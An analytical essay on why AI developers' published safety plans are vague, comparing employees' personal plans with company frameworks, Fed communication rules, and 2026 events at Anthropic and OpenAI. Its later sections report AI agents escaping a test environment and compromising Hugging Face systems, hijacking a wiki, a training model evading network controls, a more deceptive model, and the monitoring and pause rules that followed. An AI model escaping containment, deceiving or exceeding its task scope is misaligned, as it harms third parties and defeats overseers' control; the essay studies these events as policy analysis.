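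The speaker's authority also matters. Swanson and Jayawickrema compared 927 speeches and appearances before Congress by Fed chairs from 1988 to 2023 with the committee's announcements. The chairs' speeches affected share prices, Treasury yields and all but the shortest-term interest-rate futures more than the announcements did. The vice chairs' speeches had only a modest effect. Traders seem to listen most closely to the person with the most influence over the decision. By that standard, Amodei's essays should reveal more about Anthropic's conduct than Bowman's plan does.

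#### Who may speak

The Federal Reserve gives this freedom mainly to its decision-makers. Its *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026) lets committee participants explain their own views but bars them from revealing confidential information, describing what colleagues think or predicting what the committee will do. They also stop discussing the economy and monetary policy in public from the second Saturday before a meeting until the end of the day after it.

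Fed staff who see confidential material face stricter rules and should not publicly give personal opinions or predictions about future rate decisions, even with a disclaimer. At AI companies, researchers with no vote on a training run write some of the most specific safety plans. Under a rule like the Fed's, Bowman probably couldn't have published much of *The Checklist*.

People who are allowed to disagree may still not do so. Campbell (2026) found in *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits* that Fed officials other than the chair have spoken increasingly often over recent decades. Yet voting members almost never dissented in 2021 and early 2022, when outside economists disagreed widely. Lacker (2024) finds it striking that few participants expressed differing views in speeches or interviews either. Since committee members with a formal right to dissent can sound this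 much alike, a handful of similar posts by employees is weak evidence that everyone at a lab agrees.

### What review should remove

Approvers also remove mistakes, but in the model so far every deletion counts as a loss. Suppose seven of the ten claims are right and three are wrong. Each approver deletes a wrong claim 30 per cent of the time and a right one 5 per cent of the time.

| Approvers | Right claims left | Wrong claims left | Share of remaining claims that are right |
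|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| One | 6.7 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Four | 5.7 | 0.7 | 89% |
| Eight | 4.6 | 0.2 | 96% |

A good defence of review is that a reader can rely on nearly everything in the version that eight people approved. But beyond some point, each extra approver mostly removes true claims. The first four approvers remove 2.3 wrong claims and 1.3 right ones, while the next four remove only about 0.5 wrong claims and 1.1 right ones.

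The result depends on approvers being able to recognise errors. An engineer who runs the monitoring system can tell whether "we monitor every coding agent" is true, but nobody can check "AI systems will solve alignment within a year of automating research" in the same way. If approvers remove right and wrong claims equally often, the plan gets shorter but the share of right claims stays at about 70 per cent. Review should therefore improve what a company writes about its present safeguards much more than what it writes about superhuman AI.

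Reviewers can also correct a claim without deleting it. Greenblatt criticized Bowman after publication, questioning the timing of the security measures and proposing an end state, so readers of the exchange had more detail than Bowman alone had given them. A company could ask for comments like these on a draft and publish the best ones with it. But public criticism comes too late to protect any secret the published text reveals.

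A company should remove some details from a safety plan before anyone outside sees it. A security reviewer should remove directions that would help someone steal model weights, and an engineer should correct or narrow any false statement about existing safeguards. BP needed that kind of engineering review before it told investors about a safety system that didn't cover rigs it hired. Reviewers should also remove customers' private information and any promise the company doesn't intend to keep. They can reword such a promise as a recommendation if the measure is still a good idea.

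An approver's disagreement is a much weaker reason to delete a forecast, a pause trigger or the argument for a measure. Money and Banking's *Thoughts on the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy Review* recommends that the Fed simplify its joint statements and fully explain any dissent. If seven approvers of an AI company's safety plan accept a pause trigger and the eighth thinks it is too high, the company could likewise publish the trigger with the objection beside it. Its lawyers would probably resist, since a plaintiff could use the objection against the company in court.

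## What still limits an employee who writes

An employee who writes alone avoids most of the sign-off chain, but some review may remain. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing.

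The post was much blunter than most company documents. Carlsmith thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building would destroy humanity's entire future. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He wanted the world to hold off on building it until people understood far better how to do so safely. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy, or to alignment research that it would share freely.

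Anthropic's communications staff saw all this before Carlsmith published it, so they evidently tolerate a good deal. An outsider can't tell whether they asked for changes or could have insisted on any. Carlsmith also hadn't started the job yet, so Anthropic had less power over him than over a current employee, although few people would want to ignore a new employer's communications staff.

His post is less detailed than its tone suggests. It discusses Anthropic dropping out of the race but doesn't say what conditions would justify that, so a reader had to ask him. A company that already warns the public about extinction has little reason to object when an employee says the risk is large. It would have more reason to object if the employee named a test result that should make it leave the race, since journalists would ask about that result every time it released a model.

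### What employees need permission for

A company's control over what its employees say depends partly on where they say it. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has described how this probably works at large companies. Staff need permission to go on podcasts or speak to journalists on the record, and they keep it by avoiding remarks that would make an embarrassing headline. Communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast before it comes out. An unapproved interview is a much more serious offence than a provocative tweet. The researcher expected people who caused trouble to lose their access to the media, and thought a company might fire them only if they kept defying instructions.

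This is one person's impression, but it would help explain why researchers put their plans in blog posts. Critics in the same discussion thought that a lab that silenced researchers for calling the race insane would be using them to make the race look respectable. The DeepMind researcher replied that press officers are doing an ordinary job and that their caution reveals little about how the company's leaders handle safety. Both points seem fair, since a press officer may mean no harm but can still leave listeners thinking that a researcher is calmer than he or she really is.

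Published rules leave room for a careful personal plan. Under Google's code of conduct, employees must not disclose confidential information in outside posts or give the impression that they speak for the company without authority. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have gone further than most personal plans do by signing a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it.

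The law gives less protection to public posts than to private reports. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't give the same protection to someone who posts the report on a blog.

Confidentiality mostly prevents researchers from publishing their evidence, but they can still publish their conclusions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the company was doing its best but had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He could publish that judgement without revealing any experiments.

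Hubinger's admission supports the weak form of the thesis. Lawyers and investors can't be suppressing Anthropic's plan for aligning superintelligence if the person in charge of the work says there isn't one. The company may still have unpublished plans for other things, such as when to pause or whom to warn. He was also writing for himself, whereas Z.ai made its similar admission as a company.

### Shares and colleagues

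Employees who own shares lose money if their own posts lower the price. If a researcher at Anthropic holds shares worth $2 million and publishes something that lowers the price by 1 per cent, the researcher loses $20,000. A person with that many shares can absorb the loss, but colleagues lose money too. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his reading of its S-1. If each held as much as the researcher, the staff would together lose $106 million. They also couldn't easily sell before the post appeared. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule their sales in advance, and many have to wait 60 days after making the plan before they can sell.

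Warnings about extinction don't seem to have had an effect like that. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent while Anthropic was preparing its IPO. Two months later the company priced its shares above its earlier range of $70 to $78, and Mint reported that investors wanted several times as many shares as were on sale. The price might have been higher without the warnings, but they can't have frightened many buyers away. News of a failed test or a delayed model would be more likely to do that.

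Carlsmith accepted that shares create a real conflict of interest. He decided to take them for now, partly to give money away and partly for the freedom they would bring him and his family, but said he might change his mind. An Anthropic employee who discussed the decision with him thought shares had a tiny influence compared with friends at work, a secure and prestigious job, and the wish not to hurt anyone's feelings. Another reader replied that people often don't notice what biases them, which is true of friendships as well as shares.

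Shares are a stronger restraint when the company can take them back. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back the vested equity of people who left without signing an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and he kept his shares.

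Loyalty is harder to measure because it works without threats. The DeepMind researcher worried mainly that outspoken posts would lead senior managers to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them. Someone who writes such a post might accept losing that influence, but their colleagues would lose it too. Another researcher, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly while at OpenAI, even when they didn't much care whether they stayed. In hindsight, there was often nothing specific to fear. Employees could feel this way even at a company with a liberal speech policy.

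### From researcher to chief executive

Readers give more weight to a senior author, which makes some kinds of detail harder to publish. Hubinger runs a research team and does not set company policy, yet Stanciuc calls him "a serving executive" and treats his post as a report from the person responsible for the work. His colleague Samuel Marks leads research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Marks said developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and specified that he was writing in a personal capacity. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* still gave his job title, as almost any newspaper would, and followed the two men's remarks with the company's response.

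Hostile readers can go further and treat a leader's essay as a corporate manoeuvre. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that developers were growing powerful systems they didn't fully understand. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused him of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to get rules that would favour his company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark was sincere, but Clark's sincerity made little difference to how Sacks read him. The White House would probably not have replied to the same words from a junior researcher.

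The table roughly rates three authors on the same scale, according to what each can say without special permission or serious trouble.

| Author | Example | Detail allowed | Weight carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Carlsmith on whether Anthropic should one day leave the race | Wide for forecasts, recommendations and criticism. Narrow for internal evidence | Low. Readers learn what one person thinks |
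| Team lead | Hubinger on the missing alignment plan | Nearly as wide, but readers may take it as a description of the company's own work | Medium. The press reports it, and the company may have to respond |
| Chief executive | Amodei on slowing AI development | Narrow for guesses about his own company. Wide for decisions he has already made | High. Investors, rivals and officials may act on it |

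A few days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he feared nobody was ready for the consequences of continued rapid growth in machine intelligence, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24 (*„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*). He called for a coordinated slowdown across the industry and for governments to step in. This is a strong opinion from someone so senior, but he addressed it to the whole industry, and in the part RMF24 quotes he did not say what OpenAI would do alone.

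Amodei could say what his company would do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed three steps. Every frontier developer should give independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards that limit unchecked progress. Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with agreements that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and with immediate effect.

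Amodei was most specific about the one step he could order himself. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* adds that they should be able to examine a model's alignment during training. This step had an action, a responsible party and a date. In the press accounts, the other two steps have no deadline or numerical limit on progress. Few employees with the same access can count on the evaluators' freedom to publish, because they have to ask the company before publishing a finding about an unreleased model.

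The essay caused trouble that a researcher's post rarely does. Hindustan Times discussed a possible amendment to Anthropic's S-1 and whether the underwriters would lower their valuation or postpone the listing. John Coffee, the securities-law expert, said that companies often amend their filings before an IPO and can do it quickly. Anthropic listed about ten weeks later. The essay's consequences under securities law were therefore probably modest, although the consumers who brought the antitrust suit also relied on it.

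Amodei's description of the second step changed slightly over the autumn. In September, reporters described the step as an agreement among companies, with governments involved where necessary. In his November essay, Amodei described it as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He may only have been shortening it, but a lawyer would have preferred the version that puts governments first after a lawsuit treated the essay as an offer to competitors.

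A chief executive also has to defend what the company is already doing. In November Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is compatible with Hubinger's admission, since something can be possible before anyone knows how to do it. But if Amodei had written Hubinger's sentence, people would have asked why Anthropic was still training more capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify the company's strategy. Perhaps so, but Amodei may simply believe it. He has also publicly put the chance of catastrophe higher than most chief executives would, so his job has not made him very cautious in what he says about the size of the risk.

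Seniority seems to limit what an author can speculate about more than what they can promise. Carlsmith could write that Anthropic might one day need to leave the AI race, and no customer would cancel a contract over it. Amodei would find that much harder to publish, but a single paragraph from him could give outside evaluators access to the company.

### Writing after leaving

If an employer is limiting how specific a researcher's plans can be, the plans should become more specific once the researcher leaves. Leaving frees people from the press office and from some obligations to colleagues. But the test is imperfect, because former employees still have to keep the company's secrets and they also have more time to write.

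Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, gave the company's restrictions on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy on them. He also wanted more independence and more time for research. His account is good evidence that review stopped him from publishing some things, but not that any of them was a complete safety plan.

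In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. In 2025, about a year after he left, he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, which follows an imagined race to superintelligence almost month by month and has two alternative endings. He published nothing so detailed under his own name in between, which suggests that the job limited what he published. But he was already an unusually specific writer before OpenAI hired him, and after he left he had collaborators and could work on the scenario full time. *AI 2027* is also mainly a forecast of what developers might do, so it shows more about his freedom to publish predictions than his freedom to publish plans.

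The most public departure of 2026 gives less support to the idea. Jacob Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged other researchers to demand different conditions and suggested that slowing the race might take agreements between rival labs or a temporary ban on certain capability advances.

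Those are actions, but Coxon didn't attach a trigger, a date or a condition for lifting the ban. The next day Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, was more exact about the danger, giving a probability and a period of ten years. City AM reports that he also distinguished current models, whose risk he considered low, from superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems build their own successors. Leaving had made Coxon harsher towards his employers but no more specific than a colleague who stayed. He is an imperfect test, since his job was to build models and he may never have had a safety plan to publish.

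Leaving did let him talk about other people. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. A current employee who wrote that would be accusing colleagues they still had to work with. The Federal Reserve forbids its officials to describe their colleagues' views for a similar reason, but AI company employees have reason to avoid doing so even without a written rule. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon makes the claim more believable, though it also shows that at least one senior researcher wasn't softening his public statements much.

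Coxon left Anthropic after four months, although staff must stay six months before they receive any shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as strongly.

### What the author can't decide or know

Researchers can write freely partly because their posts don't decide what the company does. Hubinger can tell the public that alignment research is not clearly on track, but he can't double its budget or hold back the next model. Carlsmith can consider when Anthropic should give up the race, but the board would have to make that decision. A researcher who publishes a persuasive plan may have spent years trying to persuade the executives who could adopt it.

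The author may also misjudge what those executives intend. Suppose a researcher had written in October 2026 that Anthropic would never delay a training run unless its rivals did. Most of the evidence, including the company's own filing, would have supported the claim, but by 30 November it would have been wrong. Coxon also worried about where the pressure to keep up with rivals would lead, though he told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety because of it, according to The Free Press Journal. That worry is reasonable, but someone who has spent four months on a pretraining team is not well placed to see how the leadership would respond.

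Some critics think employees are especially unreliable judges of their company's intentions. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the argument that Anthropic's leaders have misled people and that the company is under strong pressure to seem to share its staff's values, because it needs to retain them. Anthropic's leaders would certainly dispute the serious charge of deception, but the claim about the company's incentive is easier to accept. A company that recruits people who care about safety has a reason to sound most careful when talking to them, so a researcher can be sincere but wrong about what the company will do under pressure.

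Anthropic's rules on selling shares may leave its staff better informed. Employees have to schedule their sales in advance, so they can't easily trade on what they hear, and Mint reports that the company introduced the system partly so that executives could discuss sensitive matters with them more openly. A researcher might then learn in January that the next model will be late, and why. The researcher could write a much better safety plan with that information, but couldn't publish the parts that relied on it.

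## Where the planning is done

An employee's personal plan may reveal part of a fuller plan that the company keeps private, or it may be the only plan anyone there has written. A third possibility is that it draws on ideas that researchers at several organisations have worked out together, while the company waits for something to go wrong before deciding what to do. Different evidence would support each explanation.

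| Explanation | Where plans come from | What should turn up if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden plan | The company has a detailed private plan, and employees' posts reveal parts of it. | Internal documents cover the later stages. When a danger appears, the company acts on rules it already had. |
| No plan | The company has no end-to-end plan, and employees' posts fill the gap. | Internal documents are thin in the same places as public ones, and senior staff sometimes admit it. |
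| Shared ideas | Researchers inside and outside the companies develop measures, and companies adopt them later. | Official measures have earlier versions in posts and papers, often by people who work elsewhere. |
| Reaction | Companies mostly plan after an incident. | New rules appear soon after incidents and deal with whatever went wrong. |

Vague official documents can't show whether a company has a detailed private plan or no plan. Suppose a company with such a plan would publish a vague document 90 per cent of the time, because of its lawyers, rivals and approvers, and a company without one would do so 95 per cent of the time. A reader who thought a private plan was 50 per cent likely should lower that to about 49 per cent after reading a vague document. Reading more documents from the same company wouldn't help much, since the same people approve them all.

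A candid statement from someone who would know is much stronger evidence. Suppose a company's head of alignment would publicly deny having a plan 5 per cent of the time if one existed, and 50 per cent of the time if none did. After such a denial, a reader who had put the chance that a plan existed at 49 per cent would lower it to about 9 per cent. Hubinger made a statement like this about aligning superintelligence, but not about pausing, security or anything else Anthropic may have planned for. Different explanations could be right about different parts of a company's planning.

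### Five goals from *The Checklist*

Bowman published *The Checklist* in September 2024, so readers can compare it with what Anthropic had done by late 2026. Four of the goals below come from his chapter on preparation and one from his chapter on the arrival of transformative AI. Anthropic or its staff have publicly discussed all five, so this selection probably makes the company's record look better than a random selection would.

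Bowman wanted Anthropic to keep a few detailed draft safety cases and revise them often. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases and warned that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first under its current policy, is about a hundred pages long but has a different purpose. A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough, whereas a Risk Report estimates the danger and can reach any conclusion. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic also keeps the drafts Bowman asked for.

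Bowman expected much of the evidence that safeguards work to come from automated red-teaming, in which software searches for inputs that defeat them. Anthropic finished such a system in October 2026, though the company's published comparison covered only requests for help with biological weapons. Bowman also wanted evidence that neither the model nor its monitors would fail in surprising ways on rare but important inputs, which is a much larger task.

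Bowman hoped developers would be judged by several outside organisations so widely trusted that avoiding them would look suspicious, and he thought Anthropic might commit to deferring to them. Anthropic now gives independent evaluators permanent access, and METR has reviewed part of a Risk Report. These outsiders can publish their criticism but can't stop a release. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. If the three companies also run it, the authority will have the conflict of interest Bowman wanted to avoid.

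**Preparing to pause.** Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026 but has slowed down several times since. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training, and in November Anthropic delayed a major training run by at least six weeks. Anthropic can evidently manage a short pause, but Bowman was more worried about one with no end date, and short pauses are little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with that.

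Bowman wanted the core problems of aligning a superhuman AI solved by the end of his second chapter. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams by early 2027, which would put the company in that chapter within months. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superhuman AI.

Anthropic has therefore met a narrow version of one goal and made partial progress on three, but it has no plan for the fifth. This fits the explanation that the company has no plan for the later stages. It is weaker evidence about the earlier stages, because Bowman was partly describing work that Anthropic had already begun, which the company could finish with or without a private plan.

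*The Checklist* was based on leadership discussions at Anthropic, but Bowman also wrote that most of its ideas ultimately came from outside the company and that more writers had influenced him than he could keep track of. This supports the shared-ideas explanation.

### How scaling policies reached the statute book

The scaling policy, the original form of today's safety frameworks, is the clearest case of an idea moving from individuals to institutions. METR introduced it in 2023 and worked on it with Holden Karnofsky before he joined Anthropic.

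Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and on 1 January 2026 California began requiring them from large developers. The idea went from a research organisation to a statute in a little over two years. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists METR's proposal among its influences, which helps confirm the accounts of METR and Karnofsky, who might have exaggerated their own part.

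Karnofsky had hoped for something like this because he thought a legislature could more easily require a measure that many developers had already adopted or agreed was important. He did not expect scaling policies to lead to a long voluntary pause. The people behind these policies therefore had a plan for spreading them that did not belong to any single company.

The demanding parts of the policies were less common. All twelve policies that METR compared covered deployment safeguards, accountability and future updates, and eleven covered the theft of model weights. Nine defined capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it.

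METR's original proposal let a cautious developer keep scaling if rivals rushed ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that doing so was no longer safe. California's law doesn't require a pause, so a developer never has to admit this. Karnofsky has since found that officials care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry down. Officials can more easily require what companies already do, so the parts of a proposal that demand the least of companies are the most likely to become law.

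Official plans can also follow the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices matched new requirements in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). The statute and the framework both came partly from the same 2023 proposal, so finding a measure in both does not show that OpenAI planned it independently.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had counted 1,324 signatures by early August. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called it the most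 important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

The letter's signers included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief scientist, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day. Anthropic thus endorsed a letter that its own chief executive had signed. The letter is better evidence that people at rival companies already agreed than that junior staff had changed their leaders' minds.

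The request is also far less specific than most personal plans. It has an action and a responsible party, but no trigger, date or pace. People can refuse to sign a letter if they dislike some of its claims, so anyone who wants a thousand signatures has good reason to leave out contentious details. As a result, a letter from employees can end up about as vague as an official plan, even if no lawyers edit it.

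The details came later and from fewer people. Amodei's essay in September had a similar title and included a measure that Anthropic adopted immediately. The letter may have made it easier for him to call for a slowdown, since hundreds of employees at rival companies had already said they wanted the option. But he might well have written the essay anyway.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a good test of the reaction explanation because the company took several expensive steps soon after a serious incident. In July, its AI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within weeks, OpenAI also had to deal with Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the attack but looked dangerous for other reasons.

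| Step | Had OpenAI planned it? | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls (7 August) | Yes. Its framework required safeguards during development at the "Critical" level. | Tests of Astra |
| Pausing some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | OpenAI cited no rule that required it. | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results |
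| Monitoring training runs that use tools | Partly. It already monitored the runs it considered riskiest. | Mainly the attack |
| Stopping the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days (September) | Partly. Staff had new rules for pausing suspicious activity. | A model in training got past network controls |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Partly. OpenAI had raised its alignment standards over the summer. | Poor results in alignment tests |
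| Publishing guidelines on safety cases for training (28 September) | The idea was older, but OpenAI was still writing its framework. | The summer's incidents and more capable models |

The first step is the best evidence of advance planning. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before any model came near the threshold. The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* applies its rule on Critical models even to those the company doesn't intend to release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced the pause on related work the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes the slowdown as required by the framework. This plan was official and public, so it doesn't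 support the hidden-plan explanation.

OpenAI was less prepared for an attack by a model still in training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. It also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The company already had the monitoring technique but hadn't used it where the accident happened. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

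After the incident, OpenAI published rules about as specific as anything in a personal plan. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Like the invented sentence about stopping training within 24 hours, this rule has a trigger, an action, a responsible party and a deadline. OpenAI also disclosed that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Publishing a rule like that still carried legal and competitive risks, but OpenAI now had a working system to describe and a strong reason to reassure people.

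OpenAI disputes that it was simply reacting. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as its models improved. It also credits Astra's better behaviour to long-running alignment work, which is plausible because five weeks is too short to develop a new training method. Sam Altman said in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that OpenAI also slowed down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

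Still, OpenAI kept changing its rules after things went wrong. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring and that company officials had known. OpenAI said it hadn't considered this a security incident and would write criteria for reporting such cases. On 16 September it published a disclosure framework and six reports of misbehaviour, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI's promise to write criteria suggests that it didn't already have a detailed private policy on disclosing these cases.

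Four days later, a research model in training exploited a flaw in how its network looked up addresses to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). The company has since built a "control room" that can cut off output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop command, a time limit that would have been a guess two months earlier, before the system was built.

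### Safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework.

The guidelines are fairly detailed. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several, including limits on how often a model may recognise that someone is testing it and records of agents' activity that the agents can't alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once staff or customers use the model.

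According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and training should stop automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. Giving several people a veto makes training safer here because the run can't go ahead until they all agree, but when several people can veto a published plan, they tend to strip out its detail.

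Little of the idea was new. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to older safety-critical industries and say the debate about using them for frontier AI is still at an early stage. Bowman had made them central to his plan in September 2024. A month later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as development. OpenAI adopted a version of this idea about two years after both texts, and less than three months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

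This suggests that much of the content came from shared ideas, and that OpenAI used it when it did largely because of incidents. Its guidelines resemble proposals from 2024, and they probably would have resembled them less if the company had only been improvising. OpenAI also adopted many of these ideas in the ten weeks or so after an attack, which is odd if good ideas spread on their merits alone. Some of the content came from the attack itself, such as OpenAI's test of whether models would try to break into the surrounding systems when they couldn't solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did.

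OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best counterexample to the view that labs only react to incidents. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed the scope of its task, and OpenAI withheld it before it could cause an incident outside the company. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was describing a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The incidents had led OpenAI to something closer to a standing plan, at least for the models it could already build.

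### Signs of private plans

Companies do keep some planning private. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is redacted, though all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can see the full version. The company says it removed material partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid revealing too much about its current defences to attackers. These reasons suggest that the redacted passages mostly concern the near future. They could also include a plan for superintelligence, but thousands of employees would have read it, presumably including Hubinger.

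Karnofsky's private document on when a company should pause unilaterally is better evidence of planning for difficult choices. But he wrote it himself, and Anthropic had not adopted it as a rule. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, but that describes what it does now, not necessarily what it would do later.

Incident reports show what a company had failed to prepare for. OpenAI's account of the summer revealed gaps in its monitoring and in the isolation of its research systems. Both gaps concerned models it already had, so the company needed to plan for the present as well as the distant future. An incident report can't show whether OpenAI has a plan for superintelligence that it hasn't yet needed to use.

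Other sources reveal less about the later stages. METR's November review of Anthropic's Risk Report covered models the company had already built. The consumers' lawsuit over a possible slowdown pact hasn't made anyone's files available, though it might if it reaches discovery. What Miles Brundage and Jacob Coxon described after leaving could happen at a company with or without a secret plan.

Current employees have given clearer answers. Kai Chen, OpenAI's new head of alignment research, said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. He was describing the whole industry, so OpenAI could still have a detailed plan. But his statement and Hubinger's admission together make a complete hidden plan at either company unlikely. Nobody senior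 at Google DeepMind has made a comparable statement in the sources discussed here, so its private planning is harder to judge.

### How to read a personal plan

Suppose a researcher writes, "A developer whose model fails test X should stop training within 24 hours." How much an outsider can learn from this sentence depends on where the planning is done.

If the company has a hidden plan, the sentence may reveal what the company will do. The outsider should ask whether the author had permission to publish, took part in leadership discussions, or works on test X.

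If the company has no plan, the sentence is a proposal. The outsider should ask whether test X is a good test and whether stopping would help, but shouldn't expect the company to stop. The argument matters more here than the author's job title. Greenblatt's comments on *The Checklist*, for example, were as useful as much of what insiders wrote.

If the shared-ideas explanation is right, the sentence could become a policy somewhere else. An outsider should look for versions of it at other companies and in draft laws, and check which parts survive. Judging by scaling policies, the test is more likely to survive than the 24-hour limit. Criticism is also more useful at this stage, because people can accept it without having to revise a promise.

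A good personal plan can be useful even if nobody follows it for years. If companies mostly react to events, what the plan says about test X may have no effect until a model fails that test and causes an accident. Executives will then want a measure they can adopt quickly, and they will be more likely to choose one that someone has already written and others have criticised.

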